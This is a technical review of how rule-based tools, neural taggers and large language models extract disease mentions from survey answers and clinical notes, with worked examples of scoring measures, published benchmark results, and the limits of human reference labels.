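# Reliability of large language models, rule-based systems and neural taggers for extracting disease information from survey and health-record text

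## What is disease extraction from free text, and how is it scored?

Disease extraction from free text converts ordinary written language into disease labels that researchers can count and analyse. The text may be a participant's typed answer to a health questionnaire or a hospital doctor's letter after an appointment. Deciding from such data which diseases or traits a person has is called *phenotyping*. Researchers can do this by reading the text, which is slow, or by using software. Rule-based systems use word lists and hand-written patterns, neural taggers learn from labelled examples to mark disease words, and large language models (LLMs) generate text and take instructions in plain words.

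Disease extraction is useful in cohort studies, which follow the same people over years, because many of their questionnaires include an open question for whatever the tick-boxes leave out. The Millennium Cohort Study of US military personnel asks about any further health concerns, and Leleu, Jacobson and colleagues (2011) had 27,916 informative answers to sort in *Application of latent semantic analysis for open-ended responses*. Patient registries also collect free-text answers, usually on a smaller scale. For *The evolution of the mitochondrial disease diagnostic odyssey*, a survey of 215 registry members with a rare disease, two clinicians independently categorised the free-text answers and a third broke ties, a method that would be impractical for 100,000 respondents.

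Researchers who use hospital records need the free text because the coded fields are incomplete. Remaki, Ung and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Phenotyping of Patients With Immune-Mediated Inflammatory Diseases*, looked for positive antinuclear antibody tests in 4,102 Paris patients with lupus, an autoimmune disease whose classification criteria require at least one such result. The coded laboratory data contained one for 18% of the patients, and this rose to 72% when software also processed the discharge summaries. Diagnoses made before the hospital stay can also be missing from coded fields.

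### From a sentence to a label

Suppose a questionnaire asks about long-term health problems, past or present, and a participant writes, "had asthma as a kid, mum has type 2, no heart probs". Turning this into data takes four steps.

*Finding mentions*, or named-entity recognition (NER), means marking the words that name a disease, here "asthma", "type 2" and "heart probs". Of these, a medical dictionary would list only "asthma" as written. *Assertion status* is whether a disease is present, denied, suspected, past or someone else's. Here the asthma is past, the diabetes is the mother's, and the participant denies heart trouble. *Normalisation* links each mention to one entry in a standard vocabulary, such as the US National Library of Medicine's MeSH headings or the World Health Organization's ICD-10, where asthma is J45 and type 2 diabetes is E11. The *person-level decision* then applies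 the study's definition of a case. This participant is a case if the definition is asthma at any time, but probably not if it is current asthma.

A single mistake at any step can produce a wrong label:

| Step | Possible mistake | Effect on the participant's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Finding mentions | The tool skips "asthma" | "Asthma ever" becomes no instead of yes |
| Assertion status | The tool assigns "type 2" to the participant | Diabetes becomes yes instead of no |
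| Normalisation | The tool links "asthma" to cardiac asthma, a sign of heart failure (I50.1) | Asthma disappears and heart failure appears |
| Person-level decision | The analyst counts past asthma as current | "Asthma now" becomes yes instead of no |

Some mistakes don't change the final label. A tool that misses "heart probs" still gives the right answer on heart disease, because the participant was denying it. Missing "type 2" matters only if the study collects family history. A correct final label is therefore weak evidence that every step worked. Later steps also can't recover a mention that the tool missed.

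The rule for deciding who counts as a case can matter as much as the software. Taylor, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Ascertaining and classifying cases of congenital anomalies in the ALSPAC birth cohort*, searched parents' free-text answers for key words, added the misspellings they found, and assigned ICD-10 codes by hand. They combined the results with forms completed by nurses and research staff, and counted a child only if the same kind of anomaly appeared in at least two questionnaires, which reduced 672 children to 64. The stricter rule selected more reliable cases: general practitioners' records confirmed an anomaly in 50% of the children named in two questionnaires, against 21% of those named in one. But at that 21% rate, about 128 of the 608 excluded children would also have a confirmed anomaly, twice as many as the rule kept. The study could accept this loss because it also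 took cases directly from the practitioners' records.

Disease extraction needs a rule for telling current conditions from past ones. Understanding Society's *UKHLS health conditions (hcond)*, the guide to a large UK household survey, lists separate questions on whether a professional has ever diagnosed a condition and whether the respondent still has it. Free-text answers rarely distinguish the two as clearly.

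### Survey answers and clinical notes

Survey answers are short, and people write them in everyday words and spelling. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), a paper on German survey responses, notes that such answers often give software too little context. Of the 61,507 Millennium Cohort questionnaires with something in the open box, 54.6% held only entries with no content, such as "No" or "N/A". Words can also be ambiguous. Leleu and colleagues give the example of "back", which can be a body part, a direction or an earlier time.

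The context needed to interpret a survey answer is often in the question. "Yes, since I was six" identifies a disease only if we know that the question was about, say, eczema. In *Combining Domain-Specific Models and LLMs for Automated Disease Phenotyping from Survey Data*, Beeri, Chamot and colleagues (2024) therefore used LLMs to check a tagger's choice of disease term against the preceding questions, using data from a birth cohort of 10,000 Western Australian families. Blank answers are also hard to interpret. Millennium Cohort participants in fair or poor health were nearly three times as likely to write something informative as those in very good or excellent health, but many people in poor health still wrote nothing.

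Clinical notes, by contrast, contain a lot of text about diseases the patient does not have, because doctors list what they have ruled out, what they suspect, what the patient used to have and what runs in the family. In *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 which of 17 kinds of symptom or sign each note recorded, using notes of more than 600 words. Of the model's 83 apparent false positives, 16 were errors of negation, such as counting "No ataxia" as ataxia (poor coordination). Six mixed up past and present, and four inferred a finding from a medicine, such as spasticity from a baclofen prescription.

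Abbreviations add to the difficulty of extraction. Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding*, describe a line about a heart attack and blocked coronary arteries in which commercial software misread "RAD" as reactive airway disease. Clinicians also copy text forward from one visit to the next, so a suspected disease that a later test ruled out can remain in many notes.

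This contrast is only a tendency, because records also contain terse passages. The diagnosis lines that Del-Pinto and colleagues took from outpatient letters had a median length of 28 characters, and the shortest was "MI", for myocardial infarction. *Automated ICD-10–Anchored Classification of Primary Care Text Data* (Haag, Grischott and colleagues, 2026) also describes Swiss primary-care notes as short and heterogeneous.

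### The measures

Suppose a tool labels 100 survey participants for asthma and for epilepsy, and people label the same 100 by hand. For each disease, a true positive (TP) is a participant marked as having it by both the tool and the people, and a true negative (TN) is one marked by neither. A false positive (FP) is marked only by the tool, and a false negative (FN) only by the people. The counts below are invented.

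| Disease | TP | FP | FN | TN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 18 | 2 | 2 | 78 |
| Epilepsy | 1 | 3 | 1 | 95 |

The standard measures follow from these counts:

| Measure | Formula | Asthma | Epilepsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of the tool's cases that are right | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Recall: share of true cases that the tool finds | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| F1: harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.90 | 0.33 |
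| Specificity: share of true non-cases left unlabelled | TN / (TN + FP) | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Cohen's kappa: agreement beyond chance | (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) | 0.88 | 0.32 |

Specificity is nearly the same for the two diseases, and the tool agrees with the people on 96 of 100 participants for each. Yet three of its four epilepsy labels are wrong. When a disease is rare, specificity and raw agreement mostly reflect the many easy non-cases, and a few false positives can outnumber the real cases.

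Cohen's kappa corrects for this by accounting for how often two raters would agree by chance. For asthma, the tool and the people each mark 20% of participants, so chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, and kappa is (0.96 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.88. For epilepsy, the rates are 4% and 2%, so chance agreement is 0.9416 and kappa falls to 0.32. Di Eugenio and Glass discuss this effect of prevalence in *The Kappa Statistic*. In a study by Hier and colleagues, two annotators marking 100 notes for hyperreflexia (overactive reflexes) agreed on 94, but kappa was −0.02. One had marked a single note and the other had marked five different ones, so they agreed only on notes that neither had marked.

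Kappa requires a count of true negatives, but individual mentions have no natural count because nobody can say how many phrases a tool correctly left unmarked. F1 doesn't use true negatives. *F-measure* (2025), a short explanatory note, also calls F1 "positive specific agreement" and recommends it for this situation. As the number of true negatives grows without limit, kappa converges on F1. In the epilepsy row, with 95 true negatives, the two already differ by less than 0.02.

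Results for several diseases can be averaged in two ways. The *macro* average gives every disease equal weight, so macro F1 here is (0.90 + 0.33) / 2 = 0.62. The *micro* average pools the counts first, which gives 19 true positives, 5 false positives and 3 false negatives, and a micro F1 of 0.83. Common diseases dominate the micro average, while a few errors on a rare disease can sharply lower the macro average. Some researchers combine the two methods. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information*, which uses Japanese primary-care notes, pools items within each of nine clinical categories and then averages the nine with equal weight.

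Scoring mentions also requires a rule for boundaries. *Exact* matching requires the tool to mark the same stretch of text as the human annotators, while *relaxed* matching accepts an overlap. Suppose that each participant mentions asthma at most once, so that the asthma row also counts mentions, and that in 6 of the 18 true positives the tool marked "asthma" where the annotators had marked "childhood asthma". Under relaxed matching, F1 stays at 0.90. Exact matching counts each of the six as both a false positive and a false negative, so F1 drops to 24 / 40 = 0.60.

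Beeri and colleagues used exact matching, so they counted "asthma" and "asthma episodes" as a disagreement. *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events* reports F1 scores for a neural tagger on primary-care records. In one training run, the score for drug names fell from 0.89 with relaxed matching to 0.73 with exact matching, while the score for symptoms fell from 0.67 to 0.38. The boundaries of symptoms are less clear than those of drug names. For a study that only needs to know who has asthma, most boundary errors are harmless, and relaxed scores are more informative. However, relaxed matching can also count wrong answers as correct, because "diabetes" overlaps with "diabetes insipidus", which is an unrelated disease.

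### Mentions, notes and patients

Scores also depend on what counts as one item. In the test data of *Extraction of Geriatric Syndromes From Electronic Health Record Clinical Notes*, walking difficulty accounted for 1,423 of 638,694 tokens (roughly, words), or 0.2%, but was present in 34 of 50 patients, or 68%. Precision depends heavily on how common positives are, so per-token and per-patient scores from the same data measure performance on very different tasks.

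Recall usually rises as the unit of scoring grows. If a patient's records mention diabetes twenty times and a tool finds one mention, its recall is 0.05 per mention but 1.0 for that patient. Specificity falls, however, because false positives accumulate across notes. If a tool wrongly finds diabetes in 1% of the notes of people who do not have it, and its errors are independent, someone without diabetes who has 50 notes has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, chance of at least one false positive. When one positive note makes a patient a case, a specificity of 0.99 per note therefore becomes about 0.60 per patient. Requiring two positive notes lowers the risk of a false label to about 9%, but misses patients whose disease appears only once. Real figures will differ because copied text repeats errors, but scores per note and per patient are still not directly comparable.

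### The reference standard

All of these measures compare a tool's output with a *reference standard*, the labels people make by hand, which are also uncertain. Del-Pinto and colleagues had two rheumatologists code the same 291 diagnosis lines in SNOMED CT, a very detailed clinical vocabulary. The two chose identical codes 73% of the time. They agreed on 82% of lines with one diagnosis and 8% of lines with several. Many of the differences were small. A panel of clinicians rated 98% of the human codes good or acceptable, although only 78% exactly matched the panel's own choice.

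The usual remedy is to have two people label everything and a third settle their disagreements. Beeri and colleagues did this for 100 survey records. But their annotators worked from the output of BERN2, the neural tagger under test, and people who correct an existing list may leave its errors in place, which would inflate BERN2's score. In the study by Hier and colleagues, the two annotators disagreed on 165 of 1,700 decisions. One of them, a senior neurologist, settled the disagreements, choosing their own label 93 times and the other annotator's 72 times.

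Hier and colleagues later reread GPT-5.2's 83 apparent false positives and judged 45 of them likely valid findings that the human annotators had missed. Accepting those 45 would raise the model's pooled precision from 0.76 to 0.89, based on its 345 positive assignments. The researchers left their published scores unchanged, which seems right, because they did not reread the model's 22 apparent misses or look for findings that both the model and the annotators had overlooked.

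## How do rules, neural taggers and language models find a disease?

Suppose the questionnaire respondent with childhood asthma visits a doctor, who writes, "Had asthma as a child, mother has type 2 diabetes, denies heart disease." The correct reading is that the patient had asthma in the past, the mother has diabetes, and the patient does not have heart disease. Rule-based systems, neural taggers and LLMs can all find the three disease names in a sentence this clear. They differ in how they use the words around the names and in how they handle less clear wording.

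### Rules

A rule-based system starts from a dictionary that lists all the names of a disease under one code, such as "type 2 diabetes", "T2DM" and "adult-onset diabetes". Many systems take these names from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a US National Library of Medicine resource that links vocabularies including SNOMED CT. The software splits the text into sentences and words, reduces variants such as plurals to a common form, and searches for the names. Where names overlap, it can keep the longest, so that it records "type 2 diabetes" rather than "diabetes".

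cTAKES, an open-source system first developed on Mayo Clinic records, adds some grammar to this. Components trained on clinical notes find the sentence boundaries, assign parts of speech and group words into phrases. The dictionary search then tries a phrase's words in different orders. The original version searched only within noun phrases, but the default setting of version 4 searches whole sentences, according to *Natural language processing for automated annotation of medication mentions*. That paper also points out that cTAKES assumes a writer with a medical background. *Automated SNOMED CT concept and attribute relationship detection* adds that cTAKES does not match misspelled terms.

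In the doctor's sentence, the search finds all three diseases and, on its own, would assign them all to the patient. cTAKES deals with denials through NegEx, an algorithm that Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues (2001), in *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries*, built from 35 phrases and two patterns:

- trigger phrase, up to five words, disease
- disease, up to five words, trigger phrase

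"Denies" belongs to the first pattern and stands directly before "heart disease", so NegEx marks heart disease as absent. The asthma and diabetes are unaffected because "denies" applies only to words after it. *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text*, which adapts the algorithm, gives "unlikely" as a trigger that applies to words before it. A further list contains phrases that only look like denials, such as "gram-negative", which describes a type of bacteria, and "not ruled out".

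The five-word window is a crude substitute for grammar. Chapman and colleagues give the example "The chest X-ray showed no infiltrates and EKG revealed sinus tachycardia". Only four words separate "no" from "sinus tachycardia" (a fast heartbeat), so the pattern would wrongly treat it as negated.

In 1,000 sentences from discharge summaries, NegEx caught 77.8% of the terms that physicians had marked as absent and correctly left 94.5% of the other terms alone (its specificity). That specificity is inflated because half of the sentences contained no trigger phrase, so NegEx could not wrongly negate anything in them. In the other half, its specificity was 82.5%. An older algorithm, which negated everything from the trigger to the end of the sentence, caught more of the absent terms (88.3%) but also wrongly negated many more terms. Three triggers, "no", "without" and "no evidence of", accounted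 for 82% of NegEx's correct negations, which explains why such a short list works so well.

NegEx would still record the patient as having current asthma and diabetes. *ConText* (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007) extends NegEx to cover when a condition occurred and who has it. It assumes at first that every condition is present, recent and the patient's own. A trigger changes one of these values for every condition after it, up to a stop word such as "but" or "patient" or the end of the sentence. "Mother" is a trigger, so ConText assigns the diabetes to the mother. With no stop word in between, it assigns the heart disease to her too. This does no harm here because the patient denied it, but in "mother has type 2 diabetes, eczema on both hands", the same rule would assign the patient's eczema to the mother.

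ConText wrongly labels the asthma as recent, because its triggers for past illness include "history" and "previous" but not "as a child", and it ignores the past tense of "had". In a test on 90 emergency department reports, ConText found 67% of past conditions, with a precision of 74%. For negation, both figures were 97%. It found four of the eight conditions that belonged to someone other than the patient, but eight is too few to judge how reliably it does this. Some past conditions had no trigger word at all, so a longer list would not help with those.

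ClinPhen, a tool for diagnosing genetic diseases, combines similar components with names from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a vocabulary of abnormal traits. Hier and colleagues describe it as splitting sentences into smaller parts before searching them. If it split the doctor's sentence at the commas, "mother" could affect only the diabetes. ClinPhen then discards negated findings and those of relatives, whereas cTAKES keeps and labels them, so a study of family history would need the cTAKES approach. ClinPhen ranks the remaining findings by how often and how early they appear in the note. Software that searches for the responsible gene can use this list. *ClinPhen extracts and prioritizes patient phenotypes directly from medical records* (2019) reports that ClinPhen processes 200 records in ten minutes, which would take a clinician about a week.

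### Neural taggers

A neural tagger learns from texts in which people have marked the diseases, and it does not need a dictionary to find new ones. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An encoder, usually of the BERT type, then turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Each of the encoder's layers, 12 in the standard size, mixes information from the other tokens into each vector, so "cold" gets one vector in "has a cold" and another in "cold hands".

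The encoder first trains on a large body of text without disease labels, learning to predict hidden words. The choice of text matters. In preliminary experiments for *Recognising Biomedical Names* (2021), an encoder trained on scientific papers did significantly better than the original BERT and slightly better than another biomedical encoder.

A small output layer then scores the possible labels for each token. Most taggers use the labels B (the token begins an entity), I (it is inside one) and O (it is outside). In the doctor's sentence, "asthma" should get B-DIS, where DIS stands for disease, and "type 2 diabetes" should get B-DIS, I-DIS, I-DIS. "Heart disease" should get B-DIS, I-DIS. Every other word should get O. Because B marks where an entity begins, the tagger can keep neighbouring diseases apart when someone writes "asthma eczema" without a comma.

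If the output layer chooses each label separately, the labels may not fit together. For instance, a token could be inside a disease that never began. Saha, Hasib and Polok (2026), in *A Lightweight Hybrid Transformer-CRF Architecture for Multi-Type Bangla Medical Entity Recognition*, prevent this with a *conditional random field* (CRF), a layer that scores the whole sequence of labels:

score = sum of the token scores + sum of the transition scores

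A token score measures how well a label suits a token, and a transition score measures how well a label follows the one before it. The CRF turns a label sequence's score into a probability by taking the exponential of the score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials for all possible sequences. Training raises the probability of the sequence the human annotators chose.

In an invented example, "heart" scores 2.2 for O and 2.0 for B, while "disease" scores 3.0 for I and 1.0 for O. The transition from O to I scores −10, the one from B to I scores +1, and the other relevant transitions score 0.

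| Labels for "heart disease" | Token scores | Transition score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| O, I | 2.2 + 3.0 | −10 | −4.8 |
| O, O | 2.2 + 1.0 | 0 | 3.2 |
| B, I | 2.0 + 3.0 | +1 | 6.0 |

Choosing the best label for each token separately gives the impossible sequence O, I. The CRF outputs B, I and recovers the whole disease name. It can learn the transition scores from the training data, or its designers can fix the scores of forbidden transitions at large negative values. *Optimizing small BERTs trained for German NER* (2021) describes the second variant.

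A tagger that has learned only the label "disease" does not show whether the patient has the disease, because it will mark "heart disease" with or without "denies" in front of it. Developers can follow it with a tool such as NegEx or build the assertion status into the labels. Han, Yagahara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, trained taggers on case reports with 113 categories, which separate the patient's findings from other people's and affirmed findings from denied ones. With so many categories, some are rare. One tagger reached an F1 of 0.79 for the patient's states, such as diseases and symptoms, but only 0.45 for other people's, which were about fifteen times rarer in the test data.

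### BERN2: a tagger followed by a vocabulary search

BERN2, the tool that Beeri and colleagues ran on survey answers, combines a tagger with a normaliser. In *BERN2*, Sung, Jeong and colleagues (2022) describe a tagger with a single large encoder, Bio-LM, pretrained on biomedical text. Eight small output networks share this encoder, one each for diseases, genes, drugs and five other types of entity, while separate software handles mutations. Each network has two layers and gives the probabilities that a token is at the beginning of, inside or outside an entity of its type. The paper describes no CRF layer. Sharing the encoder saves memory and time compared with the previous version, which ran a complete language model for each type.

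BERN2 then tries to match each mention to a vocabulary entry, first with hand-written rules and a dictionary. If these find no match for a disease, gene or drug, it uses a neural network called BioSyn. Sung and colleagues give the example of "oxichlorochine", which a dictionary cannot link to hydroxychloroquine unless it already lists that spelling.

Sung, Jeon and colleagues (2020), in *Biomedical Entity Representations with Synonym Marginalization*, explain how BioSyn works. One encoder turns the mention into a vector and does the same for every name in the vocabulary. The disease vocabulary in one of their tests had 71,923 names for 11,915 concepts. BioSyn scores each name against the mention:

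similarity = vector similarity + λ × spelling similarity

The first term in BioSyn's score compares meanings, so that "motrin" can match "ibuprofen". The second compares single letters and pairs of letters. The weight λ is learned in training. BioSyn returns the code of the highest-scoring name. During training, it collects 20 candidate names for each mention, half chosen for similar spelling and half for similar vectors, and adjusts the encoder to raise the combined probability of the candidates with the correct code. As the encoder improves, the wrong candidates become harder to tell from the right ones.

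On disease mentions from research abstracts, BioSyn chose the right code 91.1% of the time, and 87.6% of the time with its spelling score alone. Putting rules in front of BioSyn also adds little. On another set of disease mentions, BERN2's combination of rules and BioSyn reached 93.9%, against 93.5% for BioSyn alone and 90.7% for the rules from BERN2's previous version.

BioSyn receives only the mention, without the sentence around it. If the tagger marks "type 2" in the questionnaire answer "mum has type 2", BioSyn cannot use the other words to choose between type 2 diabetes and neurofibromatosis type 2. As the 2020 paper describes it, BioSyn also always returns the nearest name in its vocabulary, even when none is close.

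BERN2 has no step for assertion status. It should produce correct codes for asthma, type 2 diabetes and heart disease from the doctor's sentence, but a study that counted all three would be wrong about two of them. Its disease network was also trained on research abstracts, where writers spell out disease names in full. Sung and colleagues report an F1 of 0.886 for finding diseases in abstracts, but that score doesn't show how well BERN2 would do on survey answers.

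### Large language models

An LLM generates text one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the instructions, the input and the tokens it has already generated. To extract diseases, a researcher describes the task in a *prompt* and adds the text to process.

Xi, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Leveraging large language models for rare disease named entity recognition*, built prompts for OpenAI's GPT-4o from five parts. They were a statement of the task, the output format, definitions of the entity types, rules against frequent mistakes, and the text itself. One of the rules reads "Do not identify regular diseases as rare diseases." This is zero-shot use, because the prompt contains no worked examples. For the doctor's sentence, a prompt could ask for a list in JSON, a standard format that other software can read, and the ideal answer would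 be:

```
[
 {"disease": "asthma", "who": "patient", "status": "past",
  "evidence": "Had asthma as a child"},
 {"disease": "type 2 diabetes", "who": "mother", "status": "present",
  "evidence": "mother has type 2 diabetes"},
 {"disease": "heart disease", "who": "patient", "status": "denied",
  "evidence": "denies heart disease"}
]
```

A single request to a language model has been used both to find disease mentions and to decide their status, while rule-based systems and neural taggers use separate components for these tasks. Getting the language model to recognize "as a child" as a sign of past illness requires no new rule.

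**Few-shot prompts** add worked examples, each a text with its correct output. Xi and colleagues tried one to 16 examples and compared ways of choosing them. They converted each text to a vector and picked the examples nearest to the new text, which consistently worked better than picking at random. The search doesn't need labels, so experts can label only the examples it selects. They also tried giving the same examples to a group of similar inputs, which reduces the labelling further.

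**Retrieval** adds reference material to the prompt instead of worked examples. Software searches a collection, such as a disease vocabulary, for entries related to the input. For "mum has type 2", it might add the entries for type 2 diabetes and neurofibromatosis type 2. The search resembles BioSyn's, but the LLM makes the final choice using the whole sentence. If the search misses the right entry, the added text may not help. In the tests by Xi and colleagues, retrieval brought limited gains overall, although it could help GPT-4o find more signs and symptoms.

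**Fine-tuning** changes the model itself. An LLM's knowledge lies in large matrices of numbers called weights, and adjusting all of them takes a great deal of memory. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) leaves the original matrix W alone and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is a small correction:

new W = W + (α / r) × B × A

Here r is the width of the thin matrices and α sets the strength of the correction. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million weights. With r = 16, A and B together contain 131,072, or 0.8% as many. *Information Extraction from Clinical Notes* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) used this width with Meta's LLaMA models and stored the original weights at reduced precision to save more memory. The models learned to copy each sentence with tags around the medical terms. The tags show where each mention is, which a plain list does not when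 the same word occurs twice.

**Constrained decoding** forces a model's answer into a preset format, or *schema*. Before the model produces each token, software rules out every token that would break the schema, so a schema can limit the model to certain labels. Han and colleagues tested this with nine LLMs that had no fine-tuning, and for seven of them F1 changed by no more than 0.014. The format was right, but the models still picked the wrong words or labels. One of the other two models normally generates its reasoning before its answer, and its F1 fell from 0.150 to zero because the schema blocked the reasoning. When the researchers let it reason freely and constrained only the final answer, F1 rose to 0.172.

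### Why a written answer can omit or invent a disease

A tagger gives every token a label. It can miss a disease by labelling it O (outside any entity), or mark a word that isn't a disease, but it cannot skip part of its input or return a phrase that is not in the text. An LLM generates a list that has no one-to-one link to the input tokens. Ending the list is another prediction, so the model can stop before it has accounted for every mention.

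The limit that users set on output length can also cut the list short. The sentences that Han and colleagues used contained about 35 annotated mentions each. With a limit of 900 tokens, their larger fine-tuned models found 57–59% of the entities in sentences where the output hit the limit, and 91–94% in the rest. The sentences that hit the limit also contained more entities, so some of the gap may come from their difficulty. But raising the limit alone increased F1 by 0.05 to 0.09 for all nine models. A long hospital letter might hit the limit, but a questionnaire answer that names two diseases will not.

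Language models invent diseases for a different reason. The probability of the next token depends on patterns from training as well as on the text, and some terms regularly occur together in medical writing. A note that mentions metformin makes "diabetes" a likely continuation even if nobody has diagnosed it. Constrained decoding does not prevent this, because "diabetes" fits the schema.

One safeguard is to require a quotation for every label, as Hier and colleagues did with GPT-5.2. A few lines of code can then check that the quoted words occur in the note. When the researchers reviewed the model's apparent false positives, they found no clear fabrications. But a quotation check cannot detect misreadings, such as when a model quotes "no ataxia" as evidence for ataxia.

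The same freedom lets LLMs find conditions that the text does not name. Hier and colleagues mention a patient who is "clumsy on finger-to-nose testing", which a neurologist would recognise as ataxia. A disease tagger has no disease name to mark in that phrase. A tagger with a normaliser can also add a disease that nobody mentioned, if the normaliser matches a term to the wrong vocabulary entry.

### What each method needs

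The table compares the methods. All of them also need a separate set of human-labelled texts for testing.

| | Rules | Neural tagger | LLM with a prompt | Fine-tuned LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled text for development | Little or none | Often a thousand or more sentences, unless a ready-made tagger fits | None for training, some for improving the prompt | About as much as a tagger |
| Expert time | Writing and maintaining lists | Labelling text | Writing definitions and reviewing errors | Labelling text |
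| Hardware | Ordinary computer | Graphics processor (GPU) for training, ordinary computer for use | Large GPUs or an outside provider, though small models run on a good desktop | Large GPUs for the bigger models |
| Same output when rerun | Yes | Nearly always | Usually, with the right settings | Usually, with the right settings |
| What a reviewer can inspect | The rule and dictionary entry | Marked words and label probabilities | Quoted evidence, if the prompt asks for it | Marked or quoted text |

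Methods described as needing "no labelled data" can still depend on people studying example texts. Chapman and colleagues did not train NegEx on labels, but they read about 1,500 discharge summaries to find its phrases and patterns. Xi and colleagues wrote their prompt rules after studying GPT-4o's errors on labelled validation texts. Neural taggers have the most obvious need for labelled data. Hier and colleagues had to add a new output layer to a clinical encoder before it could recognise their 17 categories. With only 80 notes for each round of training, the encoder scored below both LLMs in the study, which were given no labelled notes.

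A trained tagger needs little computing power. Saha and colleagues compressed theirs until it processed a sentence in about 6 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, which lowered its F1 by 5.7 points. The largest LLaMA models that Hu and colleagues tested needed two GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, and were much slower. Smaller LLMs can run on a personal computer, and Hier and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a Mac. They also used GPT-5.2 through OpenAI's servers, which is simple to set up but means sending the notes outside the hospital, though their notes were de-identified.

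Rules always return the same output for the same text unless someone updates the dictionary. A trained tagger does too, apart from tiny numerical differences between machines, but retraining it from a different random starting point produces a slightly different tagger. Across three such runs by Han and colleagues, the taggers' F1 scores varied by less than 0.01.

LLMs normally choose each token partly at random. Setting the *temperature*, which controls this randomness, to zero makes the model choose the most probable token each time, and both Hu and Hier used this setting. The output can still vary, because small numerical differences can change the choice between tokens with similar probabilities, and every later token depends on that choice. A provider may also replace a model but keep its name. Hier and colleagues recorded the dated version they used, so others can request the same one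 while the provider still offers it.

When a rule-based system wrongly reports a disease, a reviewer can find the responsible dictionary entry or missing trigger and correct it. The correction may cause new errors elsewhere, but the reviewer can see how it works. BERN2's output shows whether the rules or BioSyn chose each code, so a reviewer knows which component to check, but it doesn't show why BioSyn chose one name over another. An LLM can give a reason for each label, but that reason is also generated text and may not reflect how the model produced the label.

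Missed diseases are harder to investigate. Rule-based systems usually miss a disease because its name is not in the dictionary. A tagger's probabilities for the missed words can show whether it nearly marked them. An LLM's list contains nothing about a disease it left out, so Hier and colleagues could review GPT-5.2's apparent false positives but not its misses.

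## Do language models mark diseases in text better than neural taggers?

The answer depends mostly on fine-tuning. An LLM given only a prompt usually marks disease names less accurately than a neural tagger trained for the job. An LLM fine-tuned on the same labelled text as the tagger usually matches or beats it, but needs far more computing power. Most of the evidence comes from studies that measure accuracy per mention of a disease, not per patient.

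Neural taggers are the usual benchmark because they did best in most earlier comparisons. *Performance of Natural Language Processing for Information Extraction From Electronic Health Records* (Dahl, 2025) reviewed 33 studies that ran at least two methods on the same cancer records. BERT-type models had the highest F1 in 13 of the 16 studies that tested them, but their average lead over other neural networks was 0.04 and not statistically significant. The review covers papers up to April 2024, and only one of them tested ChatGPT.

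### Prompted models on research abstracts

*Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two LLaMA models on 12 datasets covering six kinds of task. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. For diseases, the study used NCBI Disease, a set of 793 research abstracts in which people had marked every disease name, and scored the models by exact match. *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks* (Hou, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the protocol with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

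| Model | F1, disease names | F1, chemical names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.583 | 0.799 |
| GPT-4, one example | 0.599 | 0.833 |
| GPT-4, five examples | 0.639 | 0.798 |
| GPT-5, five examples | 0.691 | 0.874 |
| LLaMA 2 13B, fine-tuned | 0.868 | 0.915 |
| Best published tagger | 0.909 | 0.950 |

When both models were given five examples, GPT-5 closed about half of the gap between GPT-4 and the tagger for chemicals, but only about a fifth for diseases. Hou and colleagues attribute the weaker result for diseases to imprecise boundaries. Lack of medical knowledge is an unlikely reason, because GPT-5 answered 96% of a set of medical licensing questions correctly. They recommend using trained taggers for large-scale extraction and GPT-5 for ambiguous cases.

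Of the 960 disease mentions in Chen and colleagues' test set, the best prompted LLM marked 512 exactly right, while BioBERT, a publicly available tagger, marked 863. LLaMA 2 marked 148 with no example and 449 with one, so a single example did much to clarify what the researchers wanted marked. For both BioBERT and LLaMA 2, the correct and "missing" mentions add up to exactly 960, which means the missing mentions include diseases that a model found but marked with the wrong boundaries. Chen and colleagues also report boundary errors separately, but that count is hard to interpret because BioBERT's 269 boundary errors exceed its wrong and missing mentions combined (208).

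The same paper is often a source for figures on invented output, or "hallucination", but those figures come from tasks other than disease tagging, so they are weak evidence of how often an LLM adds a disease that is not in the text. When LLaMA 2 had to assign topics to abstracts with no example in the prompt, the researchers classed 102 of its replies (32%) as hallucinated. They counted any reply that failed to address the request, such as one asking the user for the list of topics. With one example in the prompt, the number fell to zero. GPT-4 gave no such replies on this task.

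*PrionNER* (Dao, Ly and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, found a smaller gap. The researchers labelled 317 abstracts about prion diseases, such as Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, with 15 types of entity, including symptoms, tests and disease subtypes. W2NER, a tagger trained on 247 of the abstracts, reached an exact-match F1 of 0.819 on the other 70. The best LLM given no examples, Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, reached 0.714. When the researchers split the 15 types into 31, the tagger's F1 fell by about 0.01 and Gemma's by 0.03.

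The two annotators who independently labelled the 70 test abstracts agreed with each other at an F1 of 0.818, almost the tagger's score. This does not show that the tagger is as good as a person, because it was scored against labels that the annotators later settled together, and each annotator would probably agree more closely with those than with the other's first attempt. Every method did poorly on mentions that overlap or have gaps, such as "heart disease" in "heart and kidney disease", with a best F1 of 0.137. These mentions are a small share of the test set, but lists of this kind are common in clinical notes.

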